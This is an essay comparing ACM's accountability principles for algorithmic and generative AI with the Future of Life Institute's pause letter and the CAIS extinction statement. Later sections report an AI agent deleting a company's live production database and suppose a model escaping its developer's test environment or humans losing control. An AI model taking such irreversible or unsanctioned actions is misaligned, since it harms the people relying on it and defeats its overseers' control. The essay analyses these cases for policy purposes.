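# The ACM US Technology Policy Committee's accountability principles compared with frontier AI safety and extinction-risk advocacy

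## ACM's policy committee and its 2022 principles for algorithmic systems

Between October 2022 and June 2023, several organisations published short documents on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI), but they focused on very different harms. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and professionals, issued principles for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and later issued a set for generative AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

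The ACM documents take an accountability approach, which aims to reduce harm by making identifiable organisations document and explain what their systems do, answer for it, and repair any damage. The approach covers any algorithmic system, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions, whether or not it uses machine learning.

FLI and CAIS represent the frontier-risk approach, which aims to prevent catastrophe by limiting or overseeing the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its main concerns are human extinction and permanent loss of human control. Neither could be reversed, so most of the effort has to come early.

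### Who writes ACM's policy statements

ACM is the world's largest educational and scientific computing society. It had about 100,000 members in 2021, roughly half of them in the United States, according to ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), a letter to the US government's standards institute. Its US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) advises Congress, the Administration, the courts and the public on developments in computing that affect policy. ACM says the committee has more than 170 volunteer members, who do most of their work in standing subcommittees. A sister committee deals with policymakers in Europe. ACM says its Technology Policy Council (TPC), which sits above both committees, oversees the society's policy work worldwide.

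The council dates from 2019. According to Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019), its ten founding members included Vinton Cerf of Google and Matthews, later a lead author of the 2022 principles. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, ACM set up the much older USTPC in the early 1990s as the US Public Policy Council, or USACM, and it became known through the debates over cryptography and key escrow (storing copies of encryption keys with a third party).

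Larry Medsker, then the new chair of USTPC, described ACM and the committee as "non-profit, non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical" in a 2023 newsletter column (Medsker 2023, *AI Policy Matters*). The committee still recommends policy to governments. After the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica affair, it sent Congress detailed recommendations on consumer privacy, which ACM (2018) announced as a call for comprehensive legal protections. It has also pushed for a ban on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems*. "Non-lobbying" seems to describe how the committee works, by answering requests for expertise and publishing its advice, more than how strong that advice may be.

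Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts a USTPC statement, the wider committee comments, and the executive committee and ACM management give final approval. ACM's members do not vote on the statement.

### The 2017 statement and what changed

The 2022 principles grew out of a two-page Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability, which the US council approved in January 2017 and its European counterpart approved that May. Its main concern was bias. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) gave the examples of job sites that might send more listings for well-paid jobs to men than to women, and computer-generated reports that might bias sentencing against African Americans.

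The statement had seven principles:

1. Awareness: everyone involved with a system should know the biases it may have.
2. Access and redress: people whom a decision harms should be able to question it and get it put right.
3. Accountability: institutions answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use.
4. Explanation: institutions should explain both the procedure and the particular decision.
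5. Data provenance: builders should record how they collected the training data and what biases the collection may have introduced.
6. Auditability: institutions should keep records that an auditor can check when someone suspects harm.
7. Validation and testing: institutions should test their models rigorously, including for discrimination.

Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the council, acknowledged that following these principles "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms", but he expected the principles to keep professionals alert to bias.

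In 2017 the US and European committees were still open to industry self-regulation. They wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that it could work, but in their experience only where people already agree on the relevant standards, and they offered the seven principles as a basis for such agreement. The principles could also inform regulation if policymakers preferred it, much as an earlier code of fair information practices had informed privacy law. The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* accordingly classifies the seven principles as professional self-regulation.

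By 2022 the committees had less faith in the market. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), which they issued jointly on 18 October, argues that market forces are unlikely to make companies weigh risks to other people when doing so conflicts with their own interests, and that public policy is therefore needed to require, or at least encourage, impact assessments, explanations and audits.

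The seven principles also became nine. "Awareness" became "minimising harm", which requires looking for harm and acting on it, whereas the older text required only awareness of it. Data provenance became part of a broader principle of transparency. Legitimacy, security and privacy, and environmental impact had no counterpart among the seven headings. In *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, slides for a 2026 workshop in Washington, Baeza-Yates (2026) matched the old "validation and testing" with the new "maintainability", which extends a check on the model into a duty that lasts as long as the system does.

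### The nine principles, from first idea to harm

Only the first principle is limited to the period before a system exists. The other eight apply at every phase of development and deployment, though each matters most at a particular stage. Baeza-Yates assigns the principles to five stages: idea, design and development, operation, failure and harm.

The *legitimacy and competency* principle covers whether a system should be built at all. Before deployment, designers need explicit authority to build the system, expertise in the field where it will operate, and a scientific basis for its intended use. The people it affects must also regard the designers as legitimate. Legal and ethical assessments must confirm that the risks are proportionate to the problem. According to a footnote, projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from pictures of faces, should not be deployed.

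*Minimising harm* adds impact assessments, which look systematically for ways a system could hurt people, particularly through discrimination. Developers should carry out an extensive assessment before deployment, and organisations should routinely reassess the systems they use. Baeza-Yates and Matthews also recommend that systems learn, where possible, from measures of actual performance, because a model that learns only from past decisions may inherit any discrimination in them.

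Once a system is running, five principles matter most. Under *transparency*, developers should document how they chose their datasets, variables and models and how they looked for bias. The system should report a confidence level for each output, and a person should step in when it is low. Developers should also help outsiders test the system in the public interest, for instance by giving them access and dropping terms of service that discourage them from publishing results. Trade secrets and privacy can justify giving access only to qualified people, but not limiting third-party scrutiny. The 2017 text included the provision on restricting access but not the one protecting third-party scrutiny.

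The committees distinguish *interpretability*, which concerns the procedure an algorithm follows, from *explainability*, which concerns a specific decision. They warn against accepting an after-the-fact rationalisation that does not reflect how the system reached its result. They add that a wrong explanation may be worse than none in some settings, such as when a symptom could point to several illnesses.

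*Maintainability* calls for records of requirements, design changes, test results, and errors found and fixed throughout the system's life. The operator may have to retrain or replace a model when conditions change, for example if a face recognition system begins scanning a population that its training data did not cover. *Security and privacy* means following good practice at every phase, including controls against weaknesses specific to algorithmic systems. *Limiting environmental impacts* means estimating carbon emissions from both training and operation, and keeping them reasonable for the accuracy the task needs.

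The *contestability and auditability* principle is meant to let people question an outcome and seek redress after something has gone wrong. Under this principle, managers should keep records of data, models, algorithms and decisions so that an auditor can replicate the result. Organisations should also publish their auditing strategies so that researchers and public interest groups can suggest improvements.

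The most important rule in the approach is in *Accountability and responsibility*. Public and private bodies are responsible for the decisions their algorithms make, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. The 2017 statement had this rule in almost the same words. Without it, a company could escape blame by choosing a model that nobody can interpret. The 2022 version also makes an organisation responsible for the entire system as deployed in its setting, so it can't avoid blame by showing that each component is sound.

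Under the same principle, when someone detects a problem, the organisation that deployed the system should write down how it plans to fix it and what would lead it to suspend the system or stop using it for good. The organisation sets those conditions itself, and the duty begins only once someone has detected a problem.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommend sorting systems into tiers by impact, with stricter transparency requirements for higher tiers and maintenance in proportion to impact. Their examples of high-impact systems are those that put human life at risk and those in regulated areas such as hiring, housing, credit and the allocation of public resources. USTPC had singled out the same four areas in March 2022, in comments on the government's AI research plan (ACM (2022)). The principles statement leaves the number of tiers and their boundaries to whoever turns it into rules.

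### An invented example: a hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a tool that reads job applications and passes some of them on to a recruiter. It passes 150 of 500 applicants from group A (30 per cent) and 90 of 500 from group B (18 per cent), so group B's pass rate is 0.6 times group A's. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this wide would occur about once in 100,000 such rounds.

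The ACM principles do not specify how large a gap must be to count as discrimination, but US employment guidelines include a numerical warning threshold. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In this example, the threshold is 24 per cent, or 120 people, and group B is 30 people short of it.

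An employer following the principles would ideally have found this gap before the tool went live, by running it on old applications as part of an impact assessment. The gap alone doesn't show whether the tool is at fault, since fewer applicants in group B may hold a licence that the job requires. But if the tool marks down career breaks, which are more common in group B and have no bearing on job performance, the employer should have it corrected before using it. In this example, the tool learned to mark down breaks from the employer's own past hiring, a risk addressed by the advice on learning from actual performance. If the tool had inferred personality from applicants' faces, the employer should never have deployed it, whatever the pass rates.

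Because hiring counts as high impact, the stricter transparency requirements apply while the tool is in use. The developer documents that career breaks were among the variables and explains how it tested for bias. A recruiter reads the applications on which the tool reports low confidence. The employer logs errors, protects the applicants' data, and repeats the comparison of pass rates when a new kind of applicant begins applying. It should also have an estimate of the tool's carbon emissions, though these are probably a minor concern for a tool of this size.

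Under the principles, a rejected applicant from group B should be able to learn how the tool ranks people and why it ranked her low. The explanation should cite her career break, which is the real reason, rather than the better-sounding "insufficient experience." She should also have some way to question the result. Because the employer kept the data and the version of the model, an auditor can rerun her application with the break removed and see whether it passes. If it does, the employer owes her a correction, such as a new review by a person. It cannot send her to the vendor, because it is responsible for the whole system as it used it. The employer should also write down what it will do next, for example that it will retrain the tool and will suspend it if group B's pass rate stays below four-fifths of group A's, a threshold the employer would choose itself.

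The principles don't guarantee her the job, a deadline for a reply, or money. Their wording on redress is rather weak, since regulators are only meant to "encourage" mechanisms for it.

### What the text leaves out

The principles are not binding. The committees call them "inspirational" and intend them to start discussions, prompt research and help develop methods of governance. Developers are "encouraged" to document their choices, and managers to provide explanations. The most firmly worded recommendations are that governments should mandate audit trails and that independent verification should be required for systems with critical impact on life and well-being.

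The principles leave liability to law and public policy, so for the applicant in the example they are only as strong as employment law, which is changing in the United States. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), whose opinions guide the executive branch, advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of the federal ban on job discrimination. The Justice Department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC then proposed withdrawing the guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though none had appeared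 at the time of writing.

An executive-branch opinion is not a court ruling, and it does not change the employer's duties under the ACM principles. But if an applicant can show a gap between 30 and 18 per cent and cannot show intent, the document she was relying on for redress may refer her to a law that officials no longer want to enforce.

The 2022 statement does not mention extinction or loss of control over advanced AI. Its most serious category is "risk to human life", and its upper tiers also include hiring and credit. The first principle could be applied to frontier models, since it requires developers to confirm before building a system that its risks are proportionate, and a frontier developer might be unable to do so. The later principles are harder to apply because they mostly assume a system already in use in a particular setting, with an operator, people it affects, and a decision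 that someone can contest.

*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also challenges that presupposition. It argues that ACM's earlier transparency and accountability principles need revision for increasingly autonomous, self-learning systems, because there may no longer be a clearly identifiable institution operating them. The employer in the hiring example is easy to identify, but a loose federation of machines that learn from one another may have no clear operator to answer for the outcome.

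## The 2023 generative AI principles and ACM's 2026 brief on AI agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after ACM's 2022 principles appeared. ACM's second set, *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies*, is dated 27 June 2023 and covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, speech, images, video or computer code. Jeanna Matthews wrote it with Ravi Jain and Alejandro Saucedo. BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) credited it to the Technology Policy Council, whose working group on generative AI Jain chaired. But in an ACM news release that October, *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023), Medsker listed it among the work of USTPC members.

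### What the 2023 statement added

The 2023 statement contains thirteen principles, although most coverage counted eight. According to *GenAI*, a summary by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), four are new and four (transparency, auditability and contestability, environmental impact, and security and privacy) adapt principles from 2022. The statement repeats the other five from 2022 unchanged, including the rule that an organisation is accountable even for decisions nobody can explain.

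The new principles deal with problems that hiring and credit tools rarely raise. When such a tool helps decide something about a person, that person can ask for reasons and appeal, but a chatbot may produce a false sentence about someone who has never used it and has no decision to appeal. Under *correctability*, providers should keep public repositories where people can report a system's errors and, optionally, add corrections. *Personal data control* would let people keep their data out of training. Matthews compared the current practice to a housecleaner secretly photographing everything in the closets and the bathroom, which nobody would accept as an innovative business model.

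*Ownership* describes a legal gap more than it sets a rule, since intellectual property law does not yet account for how these systems work. Jain told BigDATAwire that it was unclear who owns a model's output and whether liability for it falls on the provider of the base model, the provider of the service built on that model, or the creator of the content from which the output derives.

The remaining new principle, *limits on deployment and use*, contains the strictest clause in the statement. The introduction leads up to it with a warning that has no equivalent in the 2022 text.

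### "Significant or even catastrophic harm"

USTPC wrote that generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm", citing the systems' growing power, rapid evolution and wide range of uses. It added that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". The committees had already lost confidence in market forces in 2022, but here USTPC doubted existing safeguards in general.

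This warning goes beyond present harms, because growing power and rapid change are reasons to worry about the next systems at least as much as the current ones. It also covers the frontier models of the time, since the introduction lists GPT-4 among its examples.

However, the introduction names no particular catastrophe. Its list of concerns includes accuracy, disinformation, deception, ownership, bias, privacy and security, but not extinction or loss of control. It also mentions the replacement of human labour. Most of these problems were familiar by mid-2023, though a few, such as disinformation and security failures, could perhaps become catastrophic on a large enough scale.

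A TechBrief from the same summer suggests the scale of harm that ACM's experts had in mind. David Leslie and Francesca Rossi wrote the brief, which belongs to a series of short technical bulletins from the Technology Policy Council. They warned of large-scale risks to individuals, society and the planet, and called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response. The risks included misinformation, cyberattacks and environmental damage, according to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023). The June statement probably also refers to harms on the scale of a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country, which would be a catastrophe without threatening humanity as a whole. But this reading is inferred from a document by other people, and the word "catastrophic" is broad enough to include extinction.

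Leslie and Rossi also wanted governance to cover a generative system's whole supply chain, from design to deployment, with controls proportionate to the risk. Such rules would apply to the company that trains a base model as well as the bank or employer that uses it.

### The clause on high-risk systems

Under the clause, no high-risk AI system may operate without "clear and adequate safeguards". These must include a human in the loop who can check or stop what the system does, and a clear consensus among relevant stakeholders that the benefits will substantially outweigh the potential negative impacts.

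Read literally, this rule is demanding. The burden falls on whoever wants to run the system, benefits that only slightly exceed the harms aren't enough, and a single determined objector might be able to prevent a consensus. But the rule covers operation, so a company could train a model of any size before it applied. The 2022 legitimacy principle would still require the company to confirm beforehand that the risks were proportionate.

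The clause doesn't specify who decides that a system is high-risk. According to *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, providers should assess the risks of their systems and think about grading them on a scale that runs from minimal to unacceptable. The first judgement therefore falls to a company with a product to sell, which fits badly with the committees' doubts in 2022 about leaving such risks to the market. The phrase "allowed to operate" implies that someone outside the company can refuse permission, but the clause doesn't identify them.

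Matthews pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a parallel. The Act itself lists high-risk uses, such as employment, credit and education, which leaves a company less room to classify its own product. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), by Medsker and the editor Ella Scallan, described the duties for high-risk systems as already in force, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

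"Consensus" is harder to define. If the provider chooses the relevant stakeholders, their agreement may not mean much, but if everyone the system might affect must agree, hardly any system would pass. The stakeholders would also have to roughly agree on how likely the harm is.

Suppose a system would bring $100 million in benefits a year but might cause a $10 billion disaster. Someone who puts the annual chance of disaster at 0.5 per cent expects $50 million of harm a year, half the benefit, while someone who puts it at 2 per cent expects $200 million, twice the benefit. They disagree only about the probability, so further consultation won't resolve the disagreement unless it produces better evidence about that. The developer of a hiring tool can get such evidence by running the tool on old applications. There is much less evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, so a literal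 reading of the clause would stop the high-risk systems over which informed people disagree most.

A human in the loop is a useful protection only if that person has time to review the system's work and knows enough to disagree with it. Matthews similarly said that ChatGPT can reasonably help people write about subjects they know well, because they can check the result, but that relying on it for facts they cannot check is "a completely different thing".

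### Matthews on severity and probability

In the same interview, which Datanami (now BigDATAwire) published in July 2023, Matthews proposed a way to regulate AI without harming innovation too much: "laser-focus regulation on the highest severity, highest probability of consequence systems". Matthews thought most people would agree that risk management should be mandatory for such systems, and considered it a problem that it was not.

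The formula works well for a hiring tool, because discrimination can deprive people of their livelihoods and there is enough experience with such tools to estimate how often it happens. It works less well for extinction, because the severity is the highest possible but the probability is disputed. If regulators multiply the two, even a small probability could put extinction near the top of the list, whereas a sceptic would leave it off if both had to be high. Matthews did not specify which method, and the interview's examples concerned everyday use, such as a chatbot that invents facts while its promoters present it as a genius.

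Matthews was also mostly concerned with how models are used. The same model can be harmless when it writes a poem and dangerous when it gives medical advice. A limit on medical advice can therefore leave the model on the market, while a limit on training would take away both uses.

A BigDATAwire reporter wrote that ACM had "not called for a pause in AI research, as other groups have done", but this doesn't show that USTPC opposed a pause. The committee doesn't seem to object in principle to stopping a technology. AIhub reports that in 2025 USTPC reaffirmed its call for a pause on facial recognition in high-risk settings where effects on civil rights are foreseeable. That technology was already in use, and critics could identify who was likely to suffer.

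Matthews described American AI development as a "Wild West" that could not continue. ACM was working with the office of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who had suggested that federal regulation might be months away. Federal policy moved away from regulation in 2025, when President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety.

### USTPC's later statements

In an October 2023 statement, the committee applied its principles to software intended to detect AI-generated content. Simson Garfinkel, who chaired the committee's digital governance subcommittee, was the lead author. The committee advises institutions not to reject high-stakes text automatically because a detector has classified it as AI-written, even if the writer can appeal. Its examples include classroom assignments and applications for university, credit or a job. A detector that wrongly flagged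 1 per cent of human writing would flag the essays of 100 out of 10,000 students who had written their own. For images and other media, the committee would accept automatic rejection only where the risk of error is exceedingly low and a person handles appeals.

This rule is much easier to apply than the high-risk clause, because a university can tell at once whether it is complying. It is also stricter in one respect than the 2022 principles, which relied heavily on a person's ability to contest a decision afterwards. Here USTPC concluded that an appeal is not enough for some decisions.

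In ACM's release, Garfinkel explained that better detectors may not solve the problem because developers could use a working detector to build a generator that evades it. Garfinkel also wanted to bring technical expertise to "the moral panic over the use of generative AI". That remark came in a discussion of cheating and fake images, so it probably wasn't about extinction warnings.

Medsker's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* lists eleven policy documents from July 2023 to June 2024. Seven dealt with AI, covering national AI priorities, drug development, content detection, election campaigns, copyright, the government's own use of AI, and the G7's Hiroshima process. The Hiroshima comments come closest to frontier models, since that process produced international principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. The committee addressed most of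 the seven to a particular government body, often in reply to a request for comments, so officials' requests may partly explain its choice of subjects.

Medsker and Scallan give a second-hand account of USTPC's 2025 positions in AIhub. They cite the committee's policy documents as a group, so it is hard to tell which document contains which position. By their account, USTPC called for clear documentation, rigorous evaluation and effective oversight, warned that chatbots could manipulate minors, and recommended national investment in AI literacy and retraining. The last recommendation is slightly odd, because Medsker's report for 2024 describes a remit that excludes education and workforce issues.

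None of the USTPC positions in the article concerns extinction or permanent loss of control. Medsker and Scallan go somewhat further than the committee, writing that few AI leaders have acknowledged systemic risks and called for explicit limits on deployment. They name Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as one who has.

### The 2026 brief on agents

An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one. AIhub describes a US system that manages clinical workflows and can start actions independently of clinicians. Medsker and Scallan expect ethical evaluation of such systems to focus on what they do rather than what they predict. They report that in 2025 USTPC called for clear responsibility, strong monitoring and transparent governance for agents. ACM's European committee went further that October, according to AIwire, and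 proposed a fundamental rethinking of AI regulation because it considered existing EU rules insufficient for agents.

The Technology Policy Council published a TechBrief on AI agents in June 2026, covering unclear liability, security, recourse for users, and jobs. The brief is a Council publication, not a USTPC position. Medsker says the main purpose of TechBriefs is "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies", whereas USTPC has the authority to take positions. The two bodies do share people. Six of the seven people who wrote a 2024 TechBrief on automated vehicles were USTPC members.

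The 2026 brief describes an agent that deleted a company's production database, the live data its service ran on. Under ACM's 2022 rule on accountability, the company that deployed the agent is responsible, so its customers know whom to approach. But the company was also harmed, and the rule doesn't settle whether it can recover its losses from the agent's vendor or from the provider of the underlying model. Jain had raised much the same question in 2023 and wanted an answer "pretty quickly", but the Council still treated liability as unclear in 2026.

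An agent can delete only what its permissions allow. In 2022 ACM advised that people who design or operate automated systems should meet the same standards as humans who make equivalent decisions. A careful company would not let a new engineer erase live data without a second person's approval, and it could restrict an agent in the same way. The human in the loop might then be one employee who confirms any irreversible action, provided that the agent cannot give the confirmation itself.

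This has some bearing on jobs too. AIhub notes that developers who build software by instructing a language model leave many design decisions to it. A company that has replaced most of its engineers with agents may have nobody left who would recognise a dangerous command in time.

Recourse is the hardest problem for the accountability approach in this case. A rejected job applicant can ask for a second review because her application still exists. A customer whose records are gone can receive an apology or a refund, and may get the records back if the company kept a separate backup. An audit can establish what the agent did and help prevent a repeat, but it cannot restore data that has no surviving copy. The safeguards that could have helped that customer were ones the company could have put in place before it gave the agent access.

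## The pause letter and the extinction statement, set against ACM's principles

Safeguards can also begin before a company trains the model that such an agent runs on. This was the central demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

### FLI's case for a pause

FLI worried mainly about competition between AI companies, which it described as an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also said these systems were becoming about as good as people at general tasks, which raised questions about propaganda, jobs and, in the longer term, "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. FLI did not think unelected technology leaders should settle such questions.

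The pause letter concluded that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It added that they must justify that confidence better when the possible effects are larger. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and FLI replied that this point had come.

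FLI therefore asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause had to be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the call did not apply to products already on the market and affected only "a very small pool of actors".

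FLI conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would let competing companies coordinate and help build political will.

FLI wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. The precedent FLI offers is much weaker. A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A system could meet the OECD standard despite considerable doubt about its safety, as long as the remaining risk was reasonable.

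The letter also has a longer list of demands:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for telling real content from synthetic
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

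None of these depends on the pause. A government could adopt all seven while training continued.

In its FAQ, FLI answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination and bias, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental degradation, and that these and the dangers of advanced AI "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It had supported the EU's AI Act and the US risk management framework on which ACM commented in 2021. The letter cites a paper on the dangers of large language models from ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, as well as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. However, the FAQ gives FLI's views, which the signatories may not share. The letter's critics feared that the two concerns would compete for attention, which can happen even if they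 are compatible in principle.

### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. For a view to be common knowledge, the people who hold it must also know that the others hold it. A researcher who worried about extinction but feared ridicule could now see that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, had signed the statement.

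The brevity probably helped, since every added demand gives somebody a reason not to sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. None of the three chief executives appears in FLI's published selection of prominent signatories, which isn't very surprising, since the pause would have stopped their companies' largest training runs, while CAIS asked them for nothing specific.

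DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement did not explain how to reduce the risk or who should be responsible. Someone could therefore sign it and still oppose any given law. DW also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of the signatories, had recently threatened to withdraw from Europe over its planned AI rules before softening the threat.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, went slightly further in the press release, calling for guardrails and institutions before the danger arrives and for as much effort as the world has put into avoiding nuclear war. CAIS added that it was "crucial" to address the harms people already felt, but it proposed no rule for either kind of harm.

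### One confirmed signatory in common

Baeza-Yates and Matthews credit 25 people, including themselves, with work on ACM's 2022 principles. One of them, Marc Rotenberg, also signed FLI's pause letter, as president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Rotenberg's part in the ACM text was modest, listed as "comments and other assistance". Some false names appeared on the letter at first, after someone shared it early, but FLI vouched for the names at the top of the list, including Rotenberg's.

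FLI also reported that, in the week of the letter, Rotenberg's centre asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. Asking an existing regulator to act against a named company's product is close to the accountability approach. Rotenberg evidently saw no conflict between this request and a general pause.

The overlap may be larger, because others could have signed either text without appearing in the selections that FLI and CAIS show. FLI shows only about 110 of the 27,565 names, at least six of them ACM fellows, including the software engineer Grady Booch. CAIS shows about 50, none of which is among ACM's 25. People signed for themselves, so no signature is evidence of USTPC's position.

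### Harm, stage, proof and remedy

| | ACM, 2022 and 2023 | FLI letter | CAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Discrimination, wrong decisions, false information, loss of privacy; from 2023 also an unspecified "catastrophic harm" | Propaganda and job losses, up to loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
| Stage | A check before building, then mostly deployment and operation | Training, above the level of GPT-4 | Not stated |
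| Who must show what | Developers must give evidence of reliability; for high-risk systems, stakeholders must agree that benefits substantially outweigh harms | Labs must follow protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, with outside experts checking | Not stated |
| Remedy | Review, correction, redress, suspension of the system | A pause or a moratorium; later, regulation and liability | Not stated |

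FLI's letter is closer to ACM's texts than its reputation suggests. It does not use the word "extinction", and both organisations are concerned about false information and lost jobs. The gap over timing is also narrower than the table implies. In the 2023 introduction quoted by ACM SIGAI, USTPC asked for "great care" in researching, designing and developing generative AI as well as in using it. But a developer can claim to have taken great care and carry on, and the 2023 rule that would forbid something applies to a system's operation.

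Both organisations expect developers to supply the evidence. In a footnote, Baeza-Yates and Matthews urge designers and developers to show that a system is reliable, so that users don't have to take it on trust. They cite the phrase "trustworthy AI" as an example of putting that burden on users, whereas FLI uses "trustworthy" approvingly to describe the systems it wants.

The larger disagreement is over how much evidence is enough. ACM's tests weigh benefits against risks, so a large enough benefit can justify a known risk. FLI's standard for its safety protocols makes no allowance for benefits, so a model that might discover valuable drugs would still have to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

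FLI's demand for auditing is close enough to ACM's call for audit trails and independent verification that one law could cover both, but the auditors would have different jobs. An auditor under ACM's principles would use the stored data and model to reproduce a decision about a particular person, while an auditor under FLI's proposal would check whether a lab's safety protocols are sound and whether the lab has followed them, possibly before the model has made any decisions. An expert in employment discrimination might be well qualified for the first job but not for the second.

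Neither organisation offers much detail on liability. FLI's only mention of it is the phrase "liability for AI-caused harm", and ACM leaves it to law and public policy. Neither organisation answers Jain's question about which company in the chain should pay.

### Redress after an irreversible catastrophe

Redress requires a victim who can receive it and an institution that can provide it. Extinction would leave neither, so relying on redress alone seems impossible to defend.

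The prospect of paying damages makes companies careful about moderate harms, but it is too weak a deterrent when the harm could exceed a company's assets. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even for a lesser disaster, if a company with $500 billion in assets considers a step with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage.

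A better reply is that much of ACM's approach already applies before harm occurs. Developers should assess impacts before deployment, and the 2023 limits would keep a high-risk system out of operation until it had adequate safeguards. If a catastrophe can happen only after release, such as criminals using a public chatbot to attack hospitals, a strict enough limit on deployment could prevent it as effectively as a limit on training. The company could also still study the model.

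The reply fails if the damage can begin before release. Thieves might steal a newly trained model, or the model might escape the developer's test environment.

Irreversible harm isn't unique to advanced AI. FLI mentions a person who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and Baeza-Yates and Matthews discuss the imprisonment of innocent people, who can't get the lost years back. In those cases, other people survive and can change the rules. Most safety rules improve this way, but no one would be left to do this after extinction, so anyone who takes that risk seriously has to learn from smaller failures.

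### The texts applied to three cases

What follows is an analysis of the wording and does not report positions that ACM, FLI or CAIS have taken on these cases.

The pause would not help the applicants whom the hypothetical hiring tool marked down for career breaks. The pause covers only systems more powerful than GPT-4, while the tool is already in use and needs far less computing power. Even a tool built on GPT-4 would not be covered. FLI's demands for auditing and liability could help a rejected applicant, but the letter contains nothing as specific as ACM's advice that she should get an explanation and a way to question the result. The CAIS statement is not relevant to her case.

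Suppose a company plans to train a model for internal use only, with five times the computing power of its last one. Several ACM principles apply during training. The company should document its data, protect the project from intruders, estimate its carbon emissions and let people keep their personal data out, but none of these steps limits how capable the model may become.

The legitimacy principle's proportionality test might apply to a general-purpose model, but such a model doesn't address any particular problem against which to weigh its risks. A strict reader could conclude that the company developing it has no basis for going ahead, while a lenient one could let the company name a problem as broad as "slow scientific progress", which would make almost any risk look proportionate.

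FLI's approach gives a clearer answer, since a run above the threshold has to wait. The threshold is hard to set because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. FLI proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power. A company can estimate this total in advance and an inspector can check it, but the proxy gets worse as training methods improve. If a new method needs only a third of the computation for the same ability, a company can stay just under the limit and still produce a model that would once have taken nearly three times the limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or also test models during training.

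Someone who accepts the CAIS statement has a reason to care about this run but no guidance on whether to allow it.

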